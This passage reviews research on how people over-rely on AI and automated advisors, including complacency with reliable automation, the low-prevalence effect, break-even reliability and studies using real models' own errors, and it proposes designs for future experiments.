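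The same calculation for the 75% system gives an overreliance rate of only 5%, which is hard to believe because it would mean that people who got 28% of decisions wrong on their own caught nearly all of the AI's mistakes. Recruiters who saw the system's recommendations followed them only 53% of the time, which is also odd, because recruiters who ignored the system would have agreed with it about 61% of the time if their errors were unrelated to its errors. The jump from 5% to 48% is therefore poor evidence of how overreliance changes with accuracy.

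### Telling people the accuracy

Recruiters could learn about the AI from its description and from eight practice recommendations. Those recommendations would contain an average of 2 errors at 75% accuracy and 1.2 at 85%, a difference few people would notice. If the recruiters responded to accuracy at all, it was probably because of the description.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* tested the effect of disclosure more directly. The 545 participants read transcripts of a 1950s television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person, and had to identify the one telling the truth. They could then switch to an AI's guess. Some participants learned how many of the AI's five guesses were correct, but not which ones, and the others learned neither.

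| Advisor accuracy | Switched to AI's guess, accuracy hidden | Switched to AI's guess, accuracy disclosed | Change in correct answers, accuracy hidden | Change in correct answers, accuracy disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | no real change |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

When participants didn't know the AI's accuracy, they switched about equally often at every accuracy level. On average, they expected it to get three out of five right, regardless of its actual accuracy. Disclosing the accuracy therefore changed little when the AI was right 60% of the time, and it reduced switching when the AI was worse than people had assumed. This is evidence that people who can't see an advisor's errors behave according to the accuracy they expect, which is useful when applying such studies to accurate systems.

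Comparing accuracy levels is less reliable than comparing hidden with disclosed accuracy, because each level used a different set of transcripts and people found some sets harder. On their own, people got 28% right on the transcripts for the 20% advisor and 41% on those for the 40% advisor. At each level, participants read the same transcripts whether or not they were told the advisor's accuracy, so difficulty can't explain the effect of disclosure.

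In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), a study of detecting deception, the researchers varied only the machine's stated accuracy. People trusted the machine less when the figure was lower, but even a stated accuracy of 50% made them trust it more than no figure at all. This increase almost disappeared when the researchers also explained the 50% as a number of cases. That may be why disclosure worked better with the television transcripts, where participants read both that the AI's accuracy was 20% and that it had been right in one of the five sets.

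He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that familiar analogies helped people understand an AI's stated accuracy but did not necessarily improve their reliance on the AI or their results. People who know an AI's accuracy know how often to expect errors, but not which answers are wrong.

### Seeing the accuracy

In their first speed-dating experiment, Yin and colleagues found that stated accuracy matters less once people have seen how an advisor performs. In a second experiment, participants learned that the model had been right on 55% or 100% of the first twenty dates, instead of 80%. The stated accuracy had almost no effect on people who saw 55%, but it still mattered to those who saw 100%, perhaps because a perfect score gave them no reason to doubt it.

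Those groups could not be fairly compared with each other, because the researchers had changed the dates and predictions to produce each score. They designed a third experiment to allow a fair comparison and found that observed accuracy affected trust whatever the stated accuracy was. People seemed to compare the model's score with their own, and they trusted it more if it had done better, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. A model can therefore lose trust by falling short of people's expectations, even if it is still more accurate than they are.

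Rechkemmer and Yin used a crossed design, in which every stated accuracy appears with every observed one. They told people the model was 60% or 90% accurate, let them observe an accuracy of 55% or 95%, and also varied the confidence the model displayed. With this design, researchers can see whether a good record makes up for a modest description, and whether a good description makes up for a poor record. It also avoids the problem in the recruiter study, where better performance always came with a better description.

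Most of these results concern trust or agreement in general, which can rise with accuracy simply because there is more good advice to accept. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) comes closer to measuring overreliance. It compared classifiers with accuracies of 3%, 76% and 97%, and scored trust by how far people moved towards the classifier's answer and away from the truth. Every version of the 97% classifier scored higher than every version of the 76% one, and every 76% version scored higher than the 3% versions. Accuracy affected trust more than how faithfully the explanations reflected the classifier's workings.

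### Accuracy as a parameter

Many studies still use a single level of accuracy, which makes it hard to tell whether their conclusions would hold for a better or worse advisor. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, for example, the AI's accuracy was fixed at 75%. Showing people more detailed advice together with explanations raised the share of correct decisions from 61.8% to 66.9%, mostly because people accepted more advice, both correct and wrong. For each percentage point increase in how often they accepted correct advice, the rate at which they rejected wrong advice fell by 0.88 points.

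With three correct answers for each wrong one, the gains from correct answers exceed the losses from wrong ones by 0.53 points of accuracy (0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 0.88). This benefit depended on the AI's accuracy, which the researchers had chosen. If people had responded in the same way to an AI that was right half the time, they would have gained only 0.06 points, and with one that was right a quarter of the time they would have lost 0.41.

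A better study would vary the advisor's accuracy. Suppose participants see 40 answers, of which 20, 10, 4 or 1 are wrong depending on their group, making the advisor 50%, 75%, 90% or 97.5% accurate. Everyone then sees the same wrong answer on question 41. Jones and colleagues used a similar final test, which lets researchers compare how groups with different experience respond to the same error. The researchers should also use the same 40 questions at every level and choose at random which ones the advisor gets wrong. Otherwise, harder questions could explain the differences between groups, as with the television transcripts.

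At each level of accuracy, only some participants would read an accurate description of the advisor, and only some would get feedback after every answer. If only the groups with feedback respond to the advisor's accuracy, people are learning from its record. If a stated figure has the same effect without feedback, they are responding to what they believe about the advisor's accuracy, however they formed that belief. To vary the stated figure further without lying, researchers can describe several real models that give identical answers in the study, as Yin and colleagues did.

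Researchers also need to know what accuracy participants expected at the start, but asking them can change the result. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, participants who estimated the AI's accuracy before seeing its guesses relied on the 20% accurate advisor differently from those who answered the question at the end. Researchers could instead ask a separate group from the same population.

An experiment that tests four levels of accuracy, each with and without a description and with and without feedback, needs sixteen groups. Estimating an overreliance rate of 80% to within 5 percentage points takes about 246 people per group if each person sees one test error, or 3,936 in all. That is a large study, but Marcoccia and colleagues recruited 3,132 people for their film experiments.

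These experiments should produce a response curve that plots the share of wrong answers people accept against the advisor's accuracy, with a second curve for correct answers. Drawing it takes more than two accuracy levels. In the $10 example, people check the advisor and accept 40% of its errors when it is 50%, 75% or 90% accurate, but at 97.5% they stop checking and accept them all. A researcher who tested only 50% and 75% would find the same rate at both and might conclude that accuracy makes no difference. Real people differ in how well they can check and what their time is worth, so the rate would rise gradually, but a study that stopped at 75% could still miss the rise.

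## Experiments on rare failures of reliable automation

Since the early 1990s, psychologists who study pilots and control-room operators have investigated what happens to people who supervise a machine that hardly ever fails. Accidents prompted this research. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, cites the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* and a fatal Tesla crash in Mountain View, California, as examples of what can happen when people use imperfect automation badly.

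The machines in these experiments monitored gauges or sounded alarms and had little in common with a chatbot that explains its answers. The results are evidence about people, particularly how they divide their attention and how a machine's long run of successes affects it.

### Monitoring with something else to do

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran two experiments in which 40 people used a desktop flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected, was constantly high or constantly low for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

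After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency. Their main comparison was between constant and varying reliability, so it doesn't show that more reliable automation makes people less watchful. People may pay more attention to a machine whose performance keeps changing.

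When monitoring was the only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. This fits the earlier calculation of when checking is worthwhile, because looking at the gauges has little downside when there is nothing else to do. The result also suggests a limitation of most experiments with AI advisors, which give participants one question at a time and no competing work. Someone who uses an AI at work while answering email is more like the pilots who had other tasks.

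In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session, rather than repeatedly as in the experiments above. One group did the steering, fuel and engine-monitoring tasks together, another only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple vigilance task, watching a display for an occasional signal.

People doing all three flight tasks were worse at noticing the automation's failure than at noticing engine malfunctions when they had no automation. More of them caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who only monitored the engines did equally well early and late.

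The vigilance group also did worse late in the session, which makes the result harder to interpret. Their task was simple and they had no other work, so boredom or fatigue may be enough to cause a decline. But people who monitored only the engines for the same half hour didn't get worse, so time and an unbroken record of success can't fully explain the decline. The decline seems to occur only when the task is dull or competes with other work.

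*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) provides the most direct evidence on the effect of accuracy. In two studies, people manually flew a simulated aircraft while watching several displays for failures. The researchers also tested whether participants would detect a single automation failure over three sessions. As the system became more reliable, monitoring got worse and trust rose. Monitoring also got worse as people gained experience with the system, and it was worse when the displays demanded more thought. Bailey and Scerbo concluded that realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring.

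### Wrong advice and missing advice

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) compared two mistakes, overlooking a problem and accepting a wrong answer, among people who had used a decision aid that had always been correct. The aid then gave some participants incorrect advice and others none. The researchers associate missing advice with complacency and incorrect advice with automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it.

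Incorrect advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. This is probably because people can see when advice is missing and know they have to do the work themselves, while incorrect advice looks like the correct advice that came before it. A language model that doesn't know something will often give a wrong answer instead of none, so experiments in which the automation failed by giving no advice may understate the harm a rare error can do.

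The first failure matters because people have not yet seen the system fail. *The higher the tree, the harder it falls* (Wickens, 2021) compares reliable automation to a tall tree, which does more damage when it falls. The comparison is about the harm from each failure, but total harm also depends on how often failures happen. For example, if people accept 90% of the errors of an advisor that is right 99% of the time, they are misled in 0.9% of cases. If they accept only 40% of the errors of an advisor that is right 80% of the time, they are misled in 8% of cases.

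Similar effects occur with AI advice. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same face. After a round with feedback in which the AI was always right, participants relied on it more and made more mistakes when it was wrong.

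Expertise does not seem to remove the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong. However, the suggestions were wrong in 30% of the cases after the first ten, so the experiment tested how long people keep trusting advice that is often wrong more than how they respond to a rare error.

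### Why people miss rare things

When an advisor is accurate, its errors are rare targets that the user has to catch. Psychologists have studied rare targets in visual search tasks, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite experiments in which miss rates rose from 10% to 30–40% or more when targets became rarer and nothing else changed.

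In one respect, this research is closer to AI use than the older work on vigilance is. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, points out that vigilance experiments use brief signals, while a screening image stays in view until the expert moves on. An AI's written answer also stays on the screen, so a user who misses an error has usually had time to find it.

There are two possible reasons for missing more targets. People might become worse at telling targets from harmless items, or they might demand more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these as sensitivity and criterion. Suppose each image gives the observer some impression of how suspicious it is. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the average impressions from images with and without a target, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is how suspicious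 an image must seem before the observer reports a target, measured from the midpoint between those averages. If the impressions follow a normal distribution, then:

share of targets missed = Φ(*c* − *d′*/2)

share of harmless images reported as targets = Φ(−*c* − *d′*/2)

Here Φ gives the proportion of a standard normal distribution below a given value. An observer with a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0 misses 16% of targets and raises a false alarm on 16% of harmless images. Raising the criterion to 0.5 at the same sensitivity increases misses to 31% and reduces false alarms to 7%.

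Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out whether the criterion or sensitivity changes when targets are rare. Targets appeared in 1–30% of trials in the low-prevalence conditions and in 40–60% in the others. The criterion was 1.80 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13, which chance could explain. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be too high, but the researchers think missing studies are unlikely to overturn the result.

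A stricter criterion is often sensible. If 20 of 1,000 images contain a target, raising the criterion from 0 to 0.5 reduces the total mistakes made by the observer in the example from about 159 to 72, but increases missed targets from about 3 to 6. This is worthwhile unless a miss is far worse than a false alarm, as it is with cancer or a bomb.

For AI advice, a shift in criterion would mean that users still notice something odd about a wrong answer but accept it anyway. They might reject it if they expected more errors or had more to lose. If their sensitivity had fallen instead, those changes would only make them reject more answers, both right and wrong. Visual-search researchers also distinguish how much evidence people require from how long they look before giving up. Giving up early on an AI's answer would mean no longer reading it closely, and users who do that may never notice the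 oddity.

Feedback strengthens the effect. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in criterion when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Without feedback, people classifying ambiguous items can do the opposite and start to count borderline cases as the thing that has become rare. Many users of AI seldom learn whether a particular answer was correct, so the effect may be weaker for them than in the laboratory. They might even start to object to harmless imperfections in an advisor that hardly ever errs.

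The effect also occurs outside laboratory studies of students. Evans and colleagues (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found that when only 1% of cases had cancer, clinicians missed cancers that clinicians found when half of the cases had it. The clinicians thought the low-prevalence cases were real patients and knew the others were part of an experiment, which if anything should have made them more careful with the low-prevalence cases. Mitroff and Biggs (2013), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, analysed millions of trials from a smartphone game about airport screening and found that players were very poor at detecting the items that appeared least often.

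### Rare targets with an AI's help

Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, tested software that marks suspicious areas of a mammogram. People missed fewer cancers when the marks were correct but a large proportion when they were wrong. The low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare, disappeared when people had the software and were looking for several kinds of target, so an aid can remove one source of misses while adding another.

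Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people missed fewer targets overall, with no increase in false alarms, when they searched the mammogram before seeing the software's marks. This is another reason to think that experiments that collect an answer before showing the AI's advice understate how readily people accept it.

Kokje and colleagues varied how often mismatched pairs appeared in a face-matching experiment with a real AI that was about 93% accurate. Seventy-eight people judged three sets of 40 pairs of photographs. One set had 20 pairs showing different people, another had 4 and another had 2. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the sets, but participants leaned towards answering "same person" when mismatches were rare. They received no feedback, which may have weakened the effect.

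This is weak evidence about rare AI errors. The AI was wrong on three pairs in every set, so only the mismatches became rarer. In each of the two sets with few mismatches, the AI wrongly approved just one mismatched pair, so the result for that kind of error depended on how hard one pair of faces was to tell apart.

A passport check shows why the two kinds of rarity need separate tests. Suppose 1 in 100 travellers is an impostor, and the AI approves 1 in 10 impostors. An officer who relies on the AI would then meet an approved impostor once in every 1,000 travellers. This would happen more often if impostors were more common or the AI were worse, but only a worse AI would give the officer a reason to distrust the approval of an otherwise unremarkable traveller. An experiment would have to vary both the frequency of impostors and the reliability of the AI to tell which one people are responding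 to.

Other tests of automated help have used common targets. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), road hazards appeared on 50% or 100% of trials. In *Exploring Individual Differences in Reliance on AI-Assisted Visual Search*, people searched for a letter that was present half the time. These designs let researchers compare correct and incorrect help efficiently, but they don't reproduce the low expectations people have when searching for something rare.

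Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* that people who label training data also miss rare events, and that their mistakes can carry over into the AI. The AI may then fail on the same cases that its users are likely to overlook, in which case those users would be a poor safeguard.

### The 70% break-even figure

In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), Wickens and Dixon asked how reliable an aid must be before it helps. They collected 35 data points from 20 studies, each relating an aid's reliability to how much people gained or lost by using it. The regression line crossed from loss to gain at a reliability of about 70%.

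That figure can't be a general threshold, because an aid's value depends on how well the person does without it. Take a yes/no question that a person working alone gets right with probability *h* and an advisor gets right with probability *a*, and suppose their errors are independent. The person gains by switching when the advisor is right and they are wrong, which happens in a share *a*(1 − *h*) of cases. They lose by switching in the share (1 − *a*)*h* where they are right and the advisor is wrong. If they switch to right advice with probability *s* and to wrong advice with probability *w*, gains and losses are equal when:

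*a* / (1 − *a*) = [*h* / (1 − *h*)] × (*w* / *s*)

If people can't tell right advice from wrong, *w* equals *s*, and the advisor neither helps nor hurts them when it is exactly as accurate as they are. If they resist wrong advice more often than right advice, an advisor less accurate than they are can still help them.

| Person's accuracy alone | Break-even accuracy if they switch equally often to right and wrong advice | Break-even accuracy if they switch half as often to wrong advice |
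|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 70% | 70% | 54% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |

The 70% figure may therefore reflect the difficulty of the tasks in those 20 studies as much as it reflects automation. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, summarise earlier research in similar terms. Aids more reliable than the person alone improve performance, but by less than if the person depended on them completely. When reliability falls below about 75%, people may keep depending on an aid they would do better to ignore.

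Experiments on AI advice confirm that the accuracy an advisor needs to be useful varies by task. An advisor that was right half the time would probably have helped people with the film questions, but people looking for coffee with a flat map would have done worse if they had always followed the AI that scored 0.75. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), people sorted shapes into categories, and automated help clearly benefited them when the task was difficult.

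In experiments where people do two tasks at once, an aid can also help by freeing their attention. Schuler found that people accepted some loss of accuracy in detecting threats to spend more time on a tracking task. An aid slightly less accurate than its user may therefore be worth having if the other task matters enough.

Equally reliable aids can also make different kinds of errors. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots keep a simulated aircraft on course while an alarm warned them of other traffic. Over 80 events, the standard alarm missed 10 conflicts and raised 10 false alarms in the first experiment, and missed 4 and raised 16 in the second. It was 75% reliable in both, but the pilots detected conflicts more accurately and flew better in the second, even though they were less inclined to comply with the alarm.

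The gap between the number of false alarms and the number of misses grows when hazards are rare. Suppose an alarm detects 90% of hazards and goes off in 10% of safe cases, which makes it 90% accurate overall. If 10 of 1,000 cases are hazards, it will go off correctly 9 times and falsely 99 times. Only 8% of its alarms will be correct, while it will be right 99.9% of the time when it stays silent. A device that never went off would be 99% accurate but would miss every hazard. Wickens and Colcombe note that in some air traffic control systems, well over half of the alarms may be false.

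On many questions, most frontier systems are more accurate than most of their users, and so are above break-even. But a system with 95% overall accuracy may still fall below break-even on some kinds of question. If it is right 40% of the time on questions that a specialist gets right 80% of the time, consulting it can make the specialist less accurate on those questions.

### How following and checking change with reliability

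Wickens and Dixon measured whether automation helps, while Schuler studied how people behave when they use it. Schuler combined 22 studies in which participants did at least two tasks at once and an imperfect aid indicated whether something was present. Schuler distinguished blind following, where people accepted the aid's answer without looking at other information, from cross-checking, where they looked at other information before deciding.

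| When the aid's verdicts become 10 points more reliable | Blind following | Cross-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | up about 7 points | down about 5 points |
| Silence | up about 9 points | down about 9 points |

These figures support the idea that people check an accurate aid less. They are better evidence than a rise in agreement, which better advice alone can produce. But the evidence on checking is thin, because only three of the articles reported how often people checked when there was an alarm, and only two reported how often they checked when there was none.

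The lines for following and checking cross when about 70% of alarms, or 60% of silences, are correct. Schuler notes that this is close to Wickens and Dixon's break-even figure and suggests that people check appropriately. The resemblance may be a coincidence, because the crossing point describes what people do, while the break-even figure describes whether an aid helps. Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on how much is lost by doing it. Schuler presents a rule for when to check, and gives the case where all errors have equal stakes and a check loses half as much as a correct answer gains. People should then check an alarm if it has a 25–75% chance of being right, ignore it if the chance is lower, and obey it without checking if the chance is higher. The range in which they should check widens as the stakes rise.

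Extrapolating in a straight line from less accurate systems may also mispredict how people respond to very accurate ones. Schuler describes an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which lowering the share of correct alarms from 90% to 70% reduced blind following by about 25%. Lowering the share of correct silences from 98% to 93% had the same effect. Schuler interprets this as greater sensitivity to missed events. But errors became three times as common for alarms and three and a half times as common for silence, so people may have been responding to the relative change in errors. If so, an improvement from 98% to 99.5%, which removes three-quarters of the errors, could change behaviour more than the small difference in accuracy suggests.

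People can adjust with practice. Schuler had 125 students track a moving target and look for threats in drone images over 100 trials, each using one of five versions of an aid. They had to leave the tracking display to look at the images, and they learned how they had done after each trial. Their behaviour moved closer to the ideal strategy as they gained experience. However, few people get that much practice with immediate feedback from an AI they use at work.

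### One late failure per person

Ideally, a test of reliance on an accurate system would let people see it succeed many times before it failed once. Experiments with a single late failure do this, and the proposed test with a wrong answer on question 41 would too. The failure surprises participants, as it would not in a study with errors on every second question, but each participant provides only one relevant observation.

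If each participant sees only one failure, and so provides one observation, researchers can detect only large effects with small groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 80% to 50%, they need about 36 people per group. For a fall from 80% to 70%, they need about 290. Adding more failures doesn't solve this, because people respond to the second one knowing about the first. Researchers could record responses to the second failure separately to find out how quickly people recover their caution.

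The failure must also vary between participants. If everyone sees the same wrong answer, the result may depend on whether that answer is easy to catch, as with the single pair of faces in Kokje and colleagues' experiment. Giving each participant one error, chosen at random from twenty, tests a range of mistakes while keeping failure rare for each person.

Time on task is harder to control for. A person who meets the failure in the 28th minute has seen more successes than someone who meets it in the third, but is also more tired. Molloy and Parasuraman's vigilance group showed that performance can decline over time even without reliable automation. To separate the two effects, a comparison group could do the same work for 27 minutes without an advisor and then receive the same wrong answer. Any difference between the groups would come from earlier experience with the advisor.

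Even a long session can't reproduce the record of a very accurate system. A participant who sees 29 correct answers in a row has learned fairly little about how accurate the advisor is, because an advisor that is right 97% of the time would produce such a run in 41% of cases, and one that is right 99.9% of the time would do so in 97% of cases. To study how people treat the more accurate advisor, researchers must either recruit participants who have already used it for months or show participants thousands of its answers.

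## Studies that use a real model's own mistakes

Researchers can show participants a model's recorded answers, unaltered, instead of choosing when the advisor will be wrong. They can then compare how people respond to the model's right and wrong answers. *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023) did this a few months after ChatGPT appeared. In it, 118 students answered 2,828 exam questions in 25 subjects, saw GPT-3.5's answer to each one and could revise their own. They learned the correct answer before moving on. Overall, they gave right and wrong advice about the same weight, although students who also saw a written justification were better at recognising correct answers. Participants overall would have scored higher if they had trusted the model more.

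When wrong advice comes from a real model, participants see the kinds of errors that models actually make. If the questions also resemble the ones people ask in practice, the errors occur about as often as they would there. But the researchers give up control over which questions come with wrong advice, and those tend to be the ones that people also find hard.

### Questions that are hard for everyone

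Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, show how much a model's errors can overlap with people's. They reanalysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting rearrests. The AI was right 77% of the time overall. Whenever one person's judgement differed from the AI's, the researchers checked how a second person had judged the same case without advice. The second person was right 71% of the time when the AI was right, but only 47% of the time when it was wrong.

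When the AI's advice contradicted an answer people had already given, they adopted it in 34% of cases when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. In every 100 cases, the AI correctly contradicted them about 21 times and wrongly contradicted them about 13 times, so they gained about 7 correct answers from the advice and lost about 3. In another 10 cases, the AI made the same mistake the person had already made. If people kept their answers in those cases, they accepted about 13 of the AI's 23 wrong answers, an overreliance rate of roughly 55%, but the advice had changed their minds in only about 3 of those 13.

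Researchers can solve this problem by randomly assigning right and wrong answers to the same questions, but then they have to plant errors. To keep the model's natural errors, they need a control group that answers the same questions without advice. The effect of the model's wrong answers is then the difference between the two groups on the questions the model got wrong, however hard those questions are.

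### Questions the model was unsure about

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used such a control group in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, which tested whether people and a model could do better together than either alone. Their questions tested specialist knowledge, fact-finding, comprehension of long stories and the ability to spot an AI assistant behaving deceptively. On the main test set, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and individual participants 43.5%.

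The researchers then looked for questions where human help might matter most. They had the model answer each question 20 times and report its confidence, then adjusted the reported confidence to match how often the model was right at each level. From most of the sources, they kept the 10% of questions with the lowest confidence. Of the 122 questions in the resulting test set, the model got 76 wrong (62%), compared with 31% of all the test questions. Because the model's confidence was partly informative about its accuracy, selecting for low confidence doubled the error rate without anyone planting an error. At the 31% rate, the researchers would have needed about 244 questions to find 76 errors.

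One group of participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own:

| | Correct where the model was right (46 questions) | Correct where the model was wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the model's answers | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| With the model's top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Gain | 17.4 points | 5.3 points |

People who saw the model's answers scored 36 points higher on questions it got right than on questions it got wrong. A control group that did not see the answers had a gap of 24 points on the same questions, so most of the difference came from the difficulty of the questions rather than the model's advice.

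Xu and colleagues found that participants adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong. They interpret the results as overreliance because the gain of 17.4 points was statistically significant and the gain of 5.3 points was not. However, the two gains may not differ significantly from each other. If they are treated as independent, the published margins of error imply a difference of anywhere from about −2 to 26 points.

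The model's failures also didn't lower accuracy on average. People rarely knew the answers to those questions, so wrong suggestions replaced few correct answers, and the second suggestion was sometimes right when the first was wrong. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, people could answer many more of the questions correctly on their own. The control group was also not strictly unaided, because participants could search the web and use other AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI exclusively.

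Selecting questions by confidence leaves out the errors a model makes with high confidence, which may be the hardest for a user to suspect. On the questions about deceptive assistants, GPT-5-mini's confidence did not separate its right answers from its wrong ones at all. The researchers also dropped a set of factual questions from the main analysis because the model got 98.3% of them right, which left people almost nothing to improve. That was sensible for their purpose, but it removed the questions on which the model most resembled a highly accurate advisor.

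### A task built to defeat GPT-4

A model's own mistakes are rarely on questions that people find easy. In the test set used by Xu and colleagues, the model was wrong and most people were right on only 8.9% of questions. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 experiment published in *Organization Science* in 2026, included a task deliberately designed so that the model would get it wrong and people could get it right. The researchers worked with the Boston Consulting Group, and 758 of its consultants took part.

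About half of the consultants developed ideas for a new shoe, a task on which GPT-4 had done well in pretests. The other 373 had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers revised the task over several rounds of pretests to make sure that consultants could solve it but GPT-4, given the same material and simple instructions, would answer incorrectly.

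| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and advice on using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the recommendation (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Consultants with GPT-4 were right less often than those without it, by 19 percentage points when the two AI groups are combined. Instructions on how to use it didn't help and may have made things worse, although the difference between the AI groups was only borderline significant. Graders who did not know the right answer rated recommendations written with AI as more coherent, even among those that were wrong, so a manager who read only the finished document might have found the mistakes harder to spot.

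In this study, the researchers chose a task they expected GPT-4 to fail, but they didn't instruct it to give wrong answers, so the mistakes were its own. Consultants could also question it further and get a better reply, which is impossible with a fixed wrong answer. Because the task was chosen this way, the 19-point drop is an estimate of the harm when a consultant meets a task like this one. Measuring how often that happens would have required a random sample of consultants' work.

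Unlike the usual task, the case was hard for the model and fairly easy for the consultants, so wrong advice could turn many correct answers into wrong ones. Even so, 71% of those with ordinary access to GPT-4 got it right, a far higher share than in the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues. The consultants were working in their own field with all the evidence in front of them, while people answering film questions had only their memories.

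GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the article notes that a new model can make any given task solvable. A researcher repeating the experiment today would have to write a new case, and would probably find it harder to come up with one that consultants solve easily and the model doesn't.

### Physicians with a medical reference tool

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians in dermatology a model that was usually right. Each physician answered 16 exam-style questions. They first answered alone, then saw an answer from Llama-4 Scout and the medical texts it cited. They rated whether each text supported the answer and could then change their own answer. The invitation did not mention that some of the model's answers would be wrong, and the physicians never learned which ones were.

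Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts also make it possible to work out how they did where the model was right and where it was wrong:

| | Model right (644 decisions) | Model wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians correct before advice | 73% | 52% |
| Physicians correct after advice | 90% | 34% |

The model was therefore right in 87.5% of decisions. The questions it got wrong were again harder, as physicians scored 21 points lower on them before seeing any advice. But each physician answered every question before and after seeing the advice, so difficulty can't explain why their accuracy on these questions fell from 52% to 34%. The wrong advice misled some of them. Reconsidering a question could change answers even without advice, but it is unlikely to make people worse on exactly the questions the model got wrong.

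Only 48 of the 736 decisions involved a physician who was right and a model that was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of them, or 65%, with a margin of error from 51% to 78%. Their choice seems to have depended on how they judged the citations. They kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no cited text supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues warn that these figures are imprecise and that they did not vary the quality of the citations. Physicians who already found the model's answer convincing may have rated its sources more generously, so the ratings may be partly a result of trust rather than its cause.

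A better model would have made the estimate even less precise. With the same retrieval system, GPT-5 answered 93% of the larger set these questions came from correctly. At that accuracy, 736 decisions would include about 52 errors, and in perhaps 27 of those the physician would have been right before seeing the advice. Researchers would need almost twice as many physicians to learn as much about how they handle wrong advice.

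Other medical trials compare doctors who use AI with the AI on its own. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether it served as a first or a second opinion. The doctors did not do clearly better than the AI alone, but they could have reached that result in very different ways. If an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, doctors who always follow it will also be right in 90, and so will doctors who correct 5 of its 10 errors but override 5 of its correct answers. To distinguish these behaviours, researchers have to report decisions separately for right and wrong advice.

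### Work without an answer key

All of these experiments used questions with known answers. At work, people usually ask an AI because nobody has the answer yet, and they discover its errors only if something later goes wrong.

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people about AI-assisted programming, and 99.1% said they had at least once accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Only 25% read every line before running it. The 99.1% figure counts people rather than pieces of code. If just one accepted piece in 200 has a bug that later comes to light, a programmer who accepts 1,000 pieces has a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.995^1,000) of running into at least one. The same result could therefore come from an AI that often writes bad code or from one that rarely does but is used heavily. The figure also leaves out bugs that nobody has found.

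Respondents who read code more carefully reported fewer of these bugs. Checking may have stopped errors from getting through, but careful people may also work on different projects, use AI less, or remember their own habits too favourably.

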